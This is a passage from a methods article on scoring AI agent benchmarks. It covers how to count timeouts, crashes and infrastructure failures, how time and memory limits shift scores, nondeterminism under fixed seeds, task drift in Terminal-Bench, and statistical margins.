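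They also found that 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed, the same proportion as in the invented example. Counting every timeout as a failure without running the verifier would reject some correct work. *Group of Skills* (2026), a paper on how agents find stored instructions, counts timeouts as failures and keeps them in the denominator.

These rules give quite different scores for the 200 invented trials. The calculations assume that reruns turn out like the trials that already counted and that interrupted trials fail when graded.

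| Rule | Timeouts | Agent-caused crashes | Infrastructure failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Graded | Graded, or zero | Rerun if before the start, otherwise counted | 94/186 = 50.5% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Failures, after a person has checked them | Failures | Left out | 90/176 = 51.1% |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Graded | Left out if logged as an error | Left out | 94/164 = 57.3% |
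| *EverydayBench* | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun | 90/130 = 69.2% |

The rules in the first two rows differ most in how they treat infrastructure failures, but their results are less than a point apart. The large jumps come from dropping crashes and timeouts. If evaluators can settle only one question, it should be how to count trials that the agent itself failed to finish.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that each benchmark has its own retry policy and termination rules, and that a particular policy may help one model but not another. A model's high score on one benchmark and low score on another may partly reflect how each benchmark handles broken trials.

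### Endings with more than one possible cause

**Memory exhaustion.** *Accelerate Bench* counts a run against the agent if it ran out of memory and ended with exit code 137. That code shows only that something forcibly killed the process. This can happen when the container exceeds its own memory limit or when the host runs short because it is running a dozen other trials. Evaluators therefore need the memory records of both the container and the host. If the container reached a limit that the reference solution stays well below, the agent caused the crash. If the host ran short while the container was within its limit, the host caused it.

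**Provider outages.** No agent can finish a trial if its model stops responding for an hour. A 20-second interruption is harder to classify, because one harness may wait and retry while another crashes. Evaluators comparing complete agents, including their harnesses, have good reason to count that crash as a failure, since users would encounter it too. Evaluators comparing only the models should rerun the trial.

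A slow provider can also cause a timeout that looks ordinary. Inspect therefore offers separate limits on working time and clock time. An example in UK AISI's *setting limits* allows a trial 10 minutes of working time, with 30 minutes of clock time as a backstop. But if a provider does not report how long each request took, working time includes the software's repeated attempts to reach the model, so a slow service still uses up the agent's working time.

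**Refused requests.** A model might refuse to email 50,000 people because the task looks like spam. In *AOS-Bench*, 36 trials went unscored, including two that ended when Claude Opus 5 refused to continue. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of agents that attack computer networks, also excludes refusals because it treats them as interruptions by the provider. Some of its early trials hit restrictions on hacking before the researchers had obtained approved access.

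Excluding refusals makes sense for that study, which aimed to measure how well agents reason about attacks. But for a company choosing an agent to run its mailing, a refusal is a failure because the customers get no email. Refusals need their own line in the published count so that readers can calculate results with or without them.

The same study excludes trials in which the agent was still making progress when it ran out of turns. This is harder to defend, because the turn limit is part of the test and slow agents reach it more often. Excluding these trials favours slow agents, just as dropping timeouts does.

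If the verifier never returns a verdict, the fault could lie in the verifier or in the work it is grading. For example, a conversion script that loops forever will hang any verifier that runs it. The evaluators should give the verifier its own time limit, then run it again on the saved copy of the agent's work and on the reference solution. If it hangs only on the agent's work, the work is wrong, but if it also hangs on the reference solution, the verifier is broken.

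UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes transient faults, such as a network interruption, from defects, such as a bug in the scoring code or a missing reference answer. Retrying may get past a transient fault, but a defect will recur until someone fixes it. A task on which every agent times out probably has a defect, as with the four GAIA2 tasks whose verifier waited for events that never occurred.

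**Faults in a simulated user.** Banerjee and colleagues describe an early trial in which the agent had to look up the status of one order. The agent asked the customer for a PIN, which the task did not require. The language model playing the customer had no PIN, so it made one up. The agent tried that PIN 18 times and was refused each time. It also looked up the order and learned that the parcel had been delivered, but it never told the customer. The trial timed out after 10 minutes.

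Both sides contributed to this failure. The invented PIN kept the loop going, but the agent already had the answer and could have ended the trial by giving it, so counting the trial as a failure seems right. No automatic label could have settled this, which supports having a person check timeouts in trials that involve another AI system.

### Should infrastructure failures count?

The argument for excluding infrastructure failures is that the score is supposed to describe the agent. If a provider is unreliable one week, an agent tested that week will score lower than the same agent tested a month later. In the 200 trials, counting all 24 infrastructure failures against the agent lowers its rate by more than 6 points, even though it caused none of them. An evaluator with better equipment would also report higher scores for the same agent, so results from different organisations would be hard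 to compare.

The first argument for counting timeouts and crashes is that their cause can be hard to establish. An agent that fills the disk can make the whole machine fail, and the log may then show only that the machine stopped responding. Evaluators would also have to decide whether to count each unclear case, and if they already know the scores, they may unintentionally search harder for an excuse when a favoured agent has failed. Fixing the denominator at 200 removes that decision. Real users suffer from outages too, though their provider and equipment may differ from the evaluators'.

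Some evaluators use both methods. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, excludes unscored runs from its ordinary analyses but counts them as unsuccessful when comparing harnesses. It also reports the share of planned runs that received a score, which was 100% in its main evaluation and 99.5% (2,062 of 2,073) in its additional experiments.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the agent could have influenced the failure. It could not have done so before running its first command, so there is little reason to count a trial whose container never started. After that point, excluding a trial is reasonable only if evidence from outside the sandbox shows what went wrong, since the agent could have altered the records inside. Without such evidence, counting the trial as a failure is the safer choice for the main figure. This may understate the agent's ability,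 but the upper bound shows by how much.

### A rule to fix before the first trial

The evaluators can turn this into a written rule before the run starts:

1. Schedule a fixed number of trials and give every slot one ending.
2. If a trial breaks before the agent's first command, rerun it under the same settings.
3. After the first command, grade whatever the agent leaves behind, including after a timeout or crash. If damage by the agent makes grading impossible, the trial fails.
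4. Treat a later break as an infrastructure failure only if a record outside the sandbox shows the fault. Resume the trial if possible, and otherwise rerun it.
5. If the verifier fails, repair it and grade the saved copy again, without rerunning the agent.
6. Allow at most two reruns per slot. Divide the passes by the number of slots, count slots that still have no verdict as failures, and give the upper bound beside the rate.

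Whoever decides the cause of a timeout or crash should work from the equipment logs without seeing the verdict or the agent's name. The same rule must apply to every agent in the comparison.

Suppose the evaluators apply this rule to the 200 trials. They rerun the 14 that broke before the start, and seven pass. The provider's logs confirm all seven later breaks, and the evaluators rerun those trials too. Three pass, three fail, and one breaks twice more and reaches the cap. The three trials in which the verifier failed don't need rerunning, and two of them pass when the repaired verifier grades them.

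| Ending | First attempts | After reruns and regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 102 |
| Wrong answer | 40 | 49 |
| Timeout | 34 (4 pass) | 36 (4 pass) |
| Agent-caused crash | 12 | 12 |
| Infrastructure failure, including the verifier | 24 | 1 |
| **Total** | **200** | **200** |

The main figure is now 106/200, or 53.0%, with an upper bound of 53.5%. The 22 extra runs narrowed the range from 12 points to half a point. Publishing both columns shows readers how much of the result depends on reruns. Rerunning does not remove the bias that arises if long trials break more often, so the evaluators should also publish the original range of 47.0% to 59.0%.

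A rerun cap can leave a larger gap if the fault persists, so the evaluators should also decide in advance how many missing verdicts they will accept. A limit of 5% of slots would keep the bounds within 5 points of each other. If more verdicts are missing, they should repair the equipment and repeat the whole set for every agent, since the remaining trials are too incomplete to separate agents with close scores.

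## How much do time and memory limits change the score?

Evaluators choose the time and memory limits that cause timeouts and many crashes, so two evaluations of the same agent can give different scores even if they count every trial the same way. In September 2025, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed the score of an agent, OB-1, that had seemed to qualify for first place on their leaderboard. Its developer, OpenBlock Labs, had allowed 30 minutes for every task, though the limit for most was 5 minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving one student extra time in an exam. OpenBlock quickly resubmitted with the correct limits and still took first place.

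### How memory and processor limits act

A container's floor is the memory reserved for it, and its ceiling is the hard limit at which the software kills it. With a floor of 4 GB and a ceiling of 12 GB, the container in the database example would keep running when the agent briefly needs 5 GB.

Evaluators have a reason to set each container's memory ceiling equal to its reservation. A host with 64 GB can hold 16 containers that each reserve 4 GB, and if none may use more, they never compete for memory. With a ceiling of 12 GB, the same 16 containers could need 192 GB in total. A high ceiling therefore works only if the containers rarely need extra memory at the same time.

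A container that reaches its processor limit usually slows down instead of crashing, so the trial may end as a timeout. Processor and memory limits also interact. Buchanan and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which parallel software builds ran out of memory until the AI developer Z.ai reduced the number of processor cores visible to the task.

### Clock time, tokens and steps

Most time limits use wall-clock time, the time that passes on an ordinary clock, which includes waiting for the model to reply. Suppose an agent needs 90 replies to convert the customer database, plus 15 minutes to run its commands. If each reply takes 20 seconds, the agent finishes in 45 minutes, within the one-hour limit. If the model's provider is busy and each reply takes 35 seconds, the same work takes 67.5 minutes and the trial times out.

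In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in the logs of their Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs at AWS AI Labs that slow replies and repeated requests used up time the agents needed for the task. Running several trials on one machine made the delays worse, because the trials shared a network connection and nearly every task begins with software downloads. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its model service slows down when it is busy, but has not measured the effect. It suggests running an evaluation at different times of day and on several days to average out the variation.

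Evaluators can also pause the timer during delays the agent did not cause. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that look for bugs in code, counts the time for model replies and tool use but excludes maintenance pauses and time spent queuing for model access. The working-time limit in UK AISI's Inspect has a similar purpose.

Another option is to limit tokens, the words and parts of words that a model produces. Slow service does not use up a token budget. A step budget limits the number of rounds, which favours agents that put several commands into each round.

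Token and time budgets can favour different agents. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, tested the model Qwen3.5-27B on competition mathematics problems with and without the OpenCode agent harness. With the harness, the model produced 24.6% fewer tokens but took 49.6% longer, so a tight token budget would favour the harness and a tight time limit would favour the model on its own. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that token counts also aren't comparable between models or providers.

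### Anthropic's experiment with six resource settings

Anthropic noticed the effect of memory limits while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own machines. Its scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark specifies processor and memory amounts for each task. Anthropic had used these as both the minimum and the maximum, while the company that ran sandboxes for the leaderboard let containers exceed them temporarily.

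Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified amounts to no cap. The Claude model, the agent harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The specified amount (strict) | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specified amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

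The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the limits had no effect. A value of 0.40 means chance could easily explain the difference.

Tripling the limit prevented nearly two-thirds of the errors but did not clearly raise the score, because, according to Anthropic, most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a pass, that would account for less than half of the gain.

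Anthropic thinks the extra memory let agents use methods that were otherwise impossible. One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which under strict limits exhausts the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory, so the memory limit determines which approach can pass.

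In a second test, Anthropic ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, whose software repairs need less memory, 10 times each at several memory settings. The score rose with each increase in memory, but at five times the baseline memory it was only 1.54 points higher than at the baseline. Anthropic gives no significance test for that difference, so part of it may be due to chance.

The experiment was published as an engineering post by Gian Segato, an Anthropic employee. The main test used one unnamed Claude model. Other Claude models showed effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Anthropic saw signs of the same trends in other companies' models but did not test them rigorously. The post does not give the number of Terminal-Bench trials at each setting, so it is hard to tell how large a difference could have been missed when comparing resource limits up to three times the baseline.

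### A wider test without time or memory limits

Gupta and colleagues ran 13 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times with the benchmark's time and memory limits and five times without them. They summarise the gain from removing the limits as roughly 5 to 10 points, but the gains for individual models ranged from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2, with an average of 5.6.

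Removing the limits can change which model ranks higher, because it raises some models' scores more than others. With the limits, GPT-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.2-codex, and without them it scored 1 point above. But each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so this reversal could be due to chance.

The researchers removed both limits together, so the totals do not show which one mattered more. Time seems to have mattered more, because most of the gain came from five tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits and that agents solved reliably without them. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so going from always failing these five to always solving them would by itself raise a score by 5.6 percentage points.

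All five are among the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues later repaired for Terminal-Bench 2.1. The repairs did not change the time limit for four of the five, and those four still had average pass rates below 20% in the new version.

### Extending the time limit 32 times

Buchanan and colleagues tested the effect of time limits by raising each task's limit in stages to 32 times the original. For the customer-database task, the limit would rise from one hour to 32. An agent can stop as soon as it finishes, so few trials would need the full time.

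They used the longer limits to compare two agent harnesses on the same models. Codex is OpenAI's own harness, and Terminus-2 is a simple one that Terminal-Bench provides as a common baseline.

| Model | Codex's lead at the standard limit | Codex's lead at 32 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | About 20 points | Closed |
| GPT-5.4 mini | About 30 points | About 5 points |

A 20-point lead is as large as many gaps between models, and the result suggests that most of this lead came from speed. Suppose the faster harness finishes 90% of its trials within the hour, the slower one finishes 60%, and both get 80% of finished trials right. Their scores are 72% and 48%. If both could finish every trial, and the late trials were right as often as the others, both would score 80%.

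A lead that disappears with more time is weak evidence that the slower agent cannot do the work. The 5-point lead that remained with GPT-5.4 mini may reflect a real difference in ability, or chance. The experiment does not show why Terminus-2 was slower. It may have needed more rounds, written longer replies or spent more time waiting for commands to finish.

At the longest time limit, timeouts had nearly disappeared except with the small Qwen 3.5 models, so most of the remaining failures were on tasks that the agents could not solve in the settings tested. Coverage, the chance that at least one of several trials solves a task, rose with the time limit and then levelled off, at a lower point for Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B than for GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.1. GLM 5.1 reached its plateau with much less time than the others, which the final coverage figures alone don't show.

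The researchers, from Stanford and Cornell, were studying a benchmark they had helped repair. Their funders included Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the benchmark's leaderboard. Because of the cost, they tested only some of their agents with the long limits. The finding about harnesses comes from OpenAI models and a single pair of harnesses, so score gaps between other harnesses may have more to do with ability.

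### Two rules for choosing a limit

Anthropic recommends giving each task a separate memory floor and ceiling, set close enough together that scores at the floor and the ceiling differ only by noise. Containers can then survive a brief spike in memory use, but agents can't gain much from the extra memory. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this method gave a ceiling of three times the specified amount. Other benchmarks will need different multiples, so evaluators should publish the one they use.

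When a limit is too tight, Buchanan and colleagues instead raise it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the verifier need. The Terminal-Bench task writers had set limits based on their own use of resources, and in some cases even the reference solution hit the memory or disk limit. Among the 28 repaired tasks, the researchers changed the time limit on four, the memory on seven and the number of processor cores on two.

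Suppose the engineer's script and the verifier for the customer database need at most 2 GB and 20 minutes. The 1.5-times rule gives a minimum of 3 GB and 30 minutes. Those limits are enough to show that the task is possible, but the engineer already knew the old address format, while an agent has to study the records, write a script and correct its mistakes. If an agent typically needs 45 minutes, nearly every trial will time out at 30 minutes, even though that limit satisfies the rule.

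Anthropic's method uses the agents' own results, so it would reveal this kind of problem if evaluators applied it to time as well as memory. It takes more computation because it requires full runs at several settings. The answer also depends on which agents the evaluators run, and a later agent with heavier tools may need a higher limit. Buchanan and colleagues decided against tuning each task's limits because doing so would require repeated runs and add another subjective choice.

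The "within noise" standard can also be too easy to meet. With 445 independent trials at each setting and a pass rate near 60%, two settings can differ by about 6 points by chance. Chance differences are larger with fewer trials, so an evaluator who runs only a few could approve almost any ceiling. Evaluators would do better to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, then run enough trials to detect it.

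Evaluators can combine these rules by setting the minimum limits at 1.5 times what the reference solution needs, then calibrating upwards with several agents.

Terminal-Bench has since calibrated its resource settings for version 4.0, which Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates to August 2026. The maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and chose settings that did not affect the scores. Segato ran the calibration experiments. According to Terminal-Bench, every task now has an 8-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

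Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception because it sometimes timed out or exceeded the maximum reply length. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Errors from overlong replies are now among the most common remaining in the benchmark. Evaluators who relax the time limit still need to check whether another limit is now stopping agents.

### Is efficiency part of the skill?

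A limit of 8 hours, or of 32 times the standard, can hide differences in speed that users care about. If two agents convert the database equally well but one takes all night, most companies will prefer the faster one. Some jobs also have real deadlines. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* gives the example of a prompt that appears while a computer starts up and disappears before a slow agent can respond. If speed should count toward the score, Codex's 20-point lead was a fair result, because anyone using GPT-5.4 with Terminus-2 would have had to wait longer.

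The objection is sound when the question is which agent to use. It is weaker when the question is whether a model can do a task at all, as it often is in tests for dangerous abilities, where a patient attacker might let an agent run for days. A single time limit cannot settle both, so evaluators should report the score at several budgets. Two invented agents show what that adds:

| Time allowed | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
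|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 52% | 21% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 48% |
| 2 hours | 62% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 62% | 74% |

An evaluator who tested only with a one-hour limit would report that A is 12 points better, but a company that can leave the job running overnight should choose B.

Evaluators can produce such a table in two ways. *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks, runs agents separately under limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, because it treats producing a quick first solution and improving it over time as different abilities. *CheckerBench* rescores trials that have already run, using cutoffs from 10 to 50 minutes. It counts work unfinished at a cutoff as a failure and keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator.

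Rescoring old trials under a shorter time limit requires no new trials, but the agents were not working to that limit. An agent told it has 10 minutes may submit a rough answer early, so rescoring can underestimate its score under a real 10-minute limit.

Token use deserves the same treatment as time, and the most useful figure is often the number of tokens used per success. Zhou and colleagues compared OpenCode with a bare model, Gemma 4 31B, on difficult academic questions. OpenCode used 0.6% fewer tokens in total but gave 140 correct answers instead of 164, so it used 16.5% more tokens per correct answer.

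Scores from different evaluations are comparable only if the time and resource limits match. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the original processor and memory limits but a 5-hour time limit for every trial. Its comparison with Claude Code on the same model is informative because both had the same settings. The paper also compares its results with the official leaderboard, where any lead could be partly due to the longer time limit.

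Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. It based that threshold on its tests of memory and processor limits. Buchanan and colleagues closed gaps several times that size by extending time limits, so a 3-point threshold is too low when the time limits differ or are unknown.

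## What do fixed seeds and frozen environments make repeatable?

Matching the time and memory limits removes one reason why two evaluations of the same agent disagree, but others remain. A second run of the customer-database task might start from different records, use a verifier that judges the same work differently, or have an agent that happens to write a worse script. Evaluators who call an evaluation repeatable can therefore mean three different things:

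- **The same starting state.** Every trial begins with the same records, files, programs and settings.
- **The same verdict on the same final state.** The verifier gives one answer however often it grades a piece of work.
- **The same full trajectory.** The agent issues the same commands and receives the same replies from start to finish.

Evaluators can achieve the first two on most tasks. They can rarely get identical trajectories from a model that runs on another company's servers, and they seldom need them. Users will face the same variation between runs, so a fair score should include it.

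### What a seed fixes

Programs produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. In the example, a generator could use that sequence to invent the 50,000 customers and decide which 300 addresses lack a postcode. Seed 7 would produce the same customers every time, as long as nobody changed the generator.

| Source of variation | Does a seed fix it? | What else helps |
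|---|---|---|
| Task generation | Yes, with the same generator code | Storing the generated data |
| Simulated user (a language model) | Not reliably | Scripted replies, where the task allows them |
| Model sampling | Only if the model's software accepts a seed | Several trials per task |
| Model-serving hardware | No | Running the model on fixed hardware and software |
| Clocks | No | Setting the date inside the sandbox |
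| Parallel processes | No | Waiting for each process to finish before the next starts |
| Live websites | No | Saved pages or self-hosted copies |
| Package versions | No | Exact version numbers and local copies |

Even with a fixed seed, the customers may differ from trial to trial if two parallel processes draw from the same random sequence, because whichever runs first gets the next number. It is safer to generate the data once, before any trial starts, and give every trial a copy.

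*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites, including a shop, a mail service and a calendar. Each task has its own seed, which determines the user profiles, messages and items on the site. Exactly one item meets every condition in the instruction, and many tasks also include near-matches that differ only in a detail shown on the item's own page. The same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, so two agents that take the same actions on a task see the same pages and get the same verdict.

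This design provides the first two kinds of repeatability. For the third, Chung and colleagues say they cannot guarantee exact repeats with the OpenAI and Anthropic agents they tested, because those models may vary on the companies' servers. But they observed little variance across repeated runs.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks one with a lower score. At temperature zero it always picks the token with the highest score, so the output ought to be the same every time.

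But the scores themselves can change slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a model's long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of processor and on how many other requests the provider handles in the same batch.

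If two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digits of their scores can reverse their order. In an agent evaluation, one different token can alter a command, which alters the reply and everything that follows. For example, an agent that happens to look at the records by town instead of by postcode may never notice the 300 incomplete addresses.

Setting a seed does not prevent rounding differences at temperature zero, where there are no random draws to fix. It also does not stop a provider from updating a model without changing its name. Evaluators have more control over models they can run themselves, but they still have to fix the hardware, the serving software and how it groups requests.

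### A quarter of results changed on repetition

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured how often verdicts change at temperature zero. To test software that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work, they built a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks. They ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with four strategies for recovering from mistakes, and repeated everything three times from scratch.

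That gives 656 combinations of task, model and strategy. In 490 of them (74.7%), all three trials passed or all three failed. The other quarter had mixed results. The share with matching verdicts ranged from 48.8% to 90.2%, depending on the pairing of model and strategy.

An erratic verifier could in principle cause such disagreements, so the researchers audited the source code of all 82 verifiers, about 31,000 lines of Python. None uses a random number in a judgment or connects to the network, but two read the clock. One only sets file dates by a fixed offset, which cannot affect the verdict. The other waits for a local service to start and gives up after a set time, so a slow machine could change its result.

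Zhuang and colleagues conclude that nearly all the verifiers give identical verdicts on identical work, so the disagreements must come mostly from differences in the agents' actions and the replies they received. This is reasonable, although the audit relied on reading the code. Repeatable verdicts also aren't necessarily right, since a verifier that passes everything is repeatable too.

### When the verifier itself varies

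A verifier with fixed rules can still give different verdicts on the same work if the evidence it collects varies. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, applies fixed rules to what it captures through a live browser, but pages and fonts load at different speeds, so the same website can look different each time it is checked. Its developers propose repeatedly grading the same untouched, passing and failing websites and counting how often the verdict changes, but they have not yet run this test.

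Language-model graders add random variation. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, grades most tasks with fixed rules and uses a language model only for two subjective goals. In a comparison, the two methods agreed on 99.87% of cases. Fixed rules are cheaper and exactly repeatable, though they can be too strict.

Shi and colleagues list model graders and live services among the sources of error in agent benchmarks. In their own set of difficult tasks, a language model grades free-form answers and programs grade everything else. Some of those programs decide pass or fail by comparing a measured speed-up to a threshold, so a result close to the threshold could pass on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one.

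Such faults are easy to miss. When Buchanan and colleagues had AI auditors examine 34 tasks from a draft of that set, the auditors missed a grader in QCircuitBench that gave inconsistent results, but human reviewers found it. Grading one saved result ten times takes little work and would expose many of these faults.

### Live pages against saved pages

Live websites are among the least stable parts of an environment. UniACE, the framework by Zhu and colleagues that runs several benchmarks with one shared harness, can replace them with saved pages. The researchers collected the pages that each benchmark lists as its sources and checked the saved text by hand. The full study covers 15 models and more than 400,000 trials, but the comparison of live and saved pages covers only two benchmarks, with two models on each.

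| Benchmark | Model | Live pages | Saved pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | +34.5 |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | +7.5 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | +7.0 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | +37.7 |

The transcripts show some of the reasons. Some source pages had disappeared, and some sites blocked automated visitors and returned empty or garbled text. Others sent so many advertisements and menus that they used up the model's token budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B read about 127,000 tokens per task with live pages, compared with 17,000 with saved ones.

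These differences do not isolate the effect of unstable websites, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Freezing the pages made the task steadier, but it also made the answer easier to find, because the saved collection holds the right sources in clean text and leaves out most of the web. That would be true even if every live page worked.

Replacing live pages with saved ones also widened GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama-3.1-70B on MultiAgentBench Research, from 4.3 points to 35. Evaluators should treat the live and saved versions as separate tests and rank their scores separately.

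### How Terminal-Bench 2.0 decayed

Task drift occurs when a task changes after its release because something it depends on has changed. Suppose the engineer's script for the customer database installs the newest version of a software library. A year later, a new version renames a function and the script crashes, although nobody has edited the task.

Before Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released, people and AI systems reviewed its 89 tasks and tried to exploit them. Within months, its public issue trackers still had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks.

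Buchanan and colleagues then audited the whole benchmark with three AI agents. The first collected the task files, past transcripts and public complaints. The second assigned each task a type of defect and drafted a repair. The third ran the reference solution and challenged the second agent's conclusion. The agents could only propose changes, and the benchmark's maintainers decided which to accept.

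The audit led to repairs on 28 of the 89 tasks. Of these, 11 had already appeared in an earlier audit by Z.ai and five in public reports, while 14 were new (two tasks came from more than one source). Some tasks had several defects:

| Defect | Tasks | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the verifier disagree | 16 | The verifier required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction never mentioned this |
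| Task drift | 12 | A package, public service or web page changed after release |
| Environment | 8 | The memory, disk space or time was too tight even for a correct solution |

When an instruction and a verifier don't match, maintainers can change either one. Z.ai had edited the instructions to state what the verifier checks. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the verifier to accept any correct solution, because spelling out what it checks can give the agent part of the answer. But for the database file, they added the missing rule to the instruction.

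They released the repaired benchmark as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved by up to three places, but the overall order barely changed. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979). The old leaderboard was therefore a fair guide to which agents were strong or weak, but was unreliable for ranking agents with similar scores.

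Five tasks whose verifiers had rejected correct work account for about 63% of the total change across the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, in one case from 5% to 80%.

By contrast, the eight tasks whose only defect was drift had a lower average pass rate after the repairs, down from 44.8% to 40.2%. Nearly half of that fall came from one task, whose verifier had been passing incorrect work because a broken build had left it without the right answer.

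Seven of the 12 drifted tasks needed repairs to their reference solutions, probably because a reference solution is a fixed script that fails when a package is missing, while an agent can look for another version. Drift may therefore barely change the score at first, but it removes the evidence that the task is still solvable and that the verifier still works.

### Pinned versions, numbered releases and regular reruns

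Buchanan and colleagues removed outside dependencies where they could and pinned the rest. Pinning a package means always installing one exact version, such as 2.4.1, instead of the newest. Evaluators also need to pin each package's own dependencies, because those can change too.

A version label is not always enough, since a publisher can attach the same label to new content. A digest, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the content, is safer because it changes whenever the content does. Evaluators should also keep their own copy of each package, since a digest can't restore one that its publisher has deleted.

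Every repair changes the test, so maintainers should publish repairs as a new numbered release. Buchanan and colleagues recommend a digest for each task and a public record of what changed. A score on version 2.0 then stays meaningful for that version, but nobody should compare it directly with a score on 2.1.

RegRegularly rerunning the reference solution reveals drift that these precautions miss. In the Terminal-Bench audit, cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, but every case of drift the researchers found had broken the reference solution. The maintainers' tools can now rebuild a task and run its reference solution whenever someone proposes a change. Tasks also drift when nobody has proposed a change, so the same check should run on a schedule and before each large evaluation.

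Rerunning the reference solution misses changes that don't break it. If someone publishes the answer on a website that the agent can reach, the task becomes easier but the reference solution still passes. It can also pass if the verifier has become too lenient, so evaluators should also rerun a deliberately wrong submission and confirm that it still fails.

Even a fully frozen environment can stop working over time because security certificates, which programs use to confirm a server's identity, expire. A self-hosted shopping site that worked last year may refuse connections this year unless the evaluators renew its certificate or set the sandbox's clock back.

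### Why repeated trials are still needed

Fixed seeds and frozen environments don't make the agent do the same thing twice, so a score from one run is partly luck. If the agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, the variance of one trial, a measure of how much results differ between runs, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a task it passes 90% of the time, and zero for a task it always passes or always fails.

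Let *v* be the average of these variances over *n* fixed tasks, with *k* independent trials on each. The standard error of the overall score, its typical distance from the long-run average, is

√(*v* / (*nk*))

The 95% margin is about 1.96 times this. For the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench and *v* = 0.12, the margin is ±7.2 points with one trial per task and ±3.2 points with five. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

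Evaluators can estimate *v* from repeated trials. Zhuang and colleagues found mixed verdicts in a quarter of the combinations. Three trials have a sample variance of one third if their verdicts are mixed and zero if they all match, so *v* averages about 0.084. On 82 tasks, this gives a margin of 6.3 points with one trial per task and 3.6 points with three.

Overall scores can vary much less between runs than results on individual tasks. The least steady pairing was GPT-5.4 with a monitor that blocked actions it classified as unsafe. Across three runs, 42 of its 82 tasks had mixed verdicts, but the standard deviation of the overall score was only 1.2 points because tasks that changed from fail to pass offset tasks that changed the other way. With that many mixed verdicts, the formula gives an expected spread of about 4.6 points, so the close agreement was probably luck. Three runs are too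 few to measure the spread of a score directly.

The same noise affects comparisons between releases. Two scores from single trials on 89 tasks can differ by about 10 points by chance, even with the same agent and tasks. Some of the score changes between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 may therefore be due to chance, not the repairs.

### Fixed tasks or a sample of tasks

The formula treats the 89 tasks as the whole subject of interest, which is right for measuring how well the agent does on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But most readers want to know how well it does at command-line work in general. The tasks are then a sample, and a different 89 might have been easier or harder.

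The standard error then has a second part. If *b* is the variance of the agent's pass chance from one task to another, it becomes

√(*b*/*n* + *v*/(*nk*))

If the agent passes 60% of trials overall, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Subtracting *v* = 0.12 leaves *b* = 0.12.

| Trials per task | Margin for these 89 tasks | Margin if they are a sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 points | 10.2 points |
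| 5 | 3.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 20 | 1.6 points | 7.4 points |

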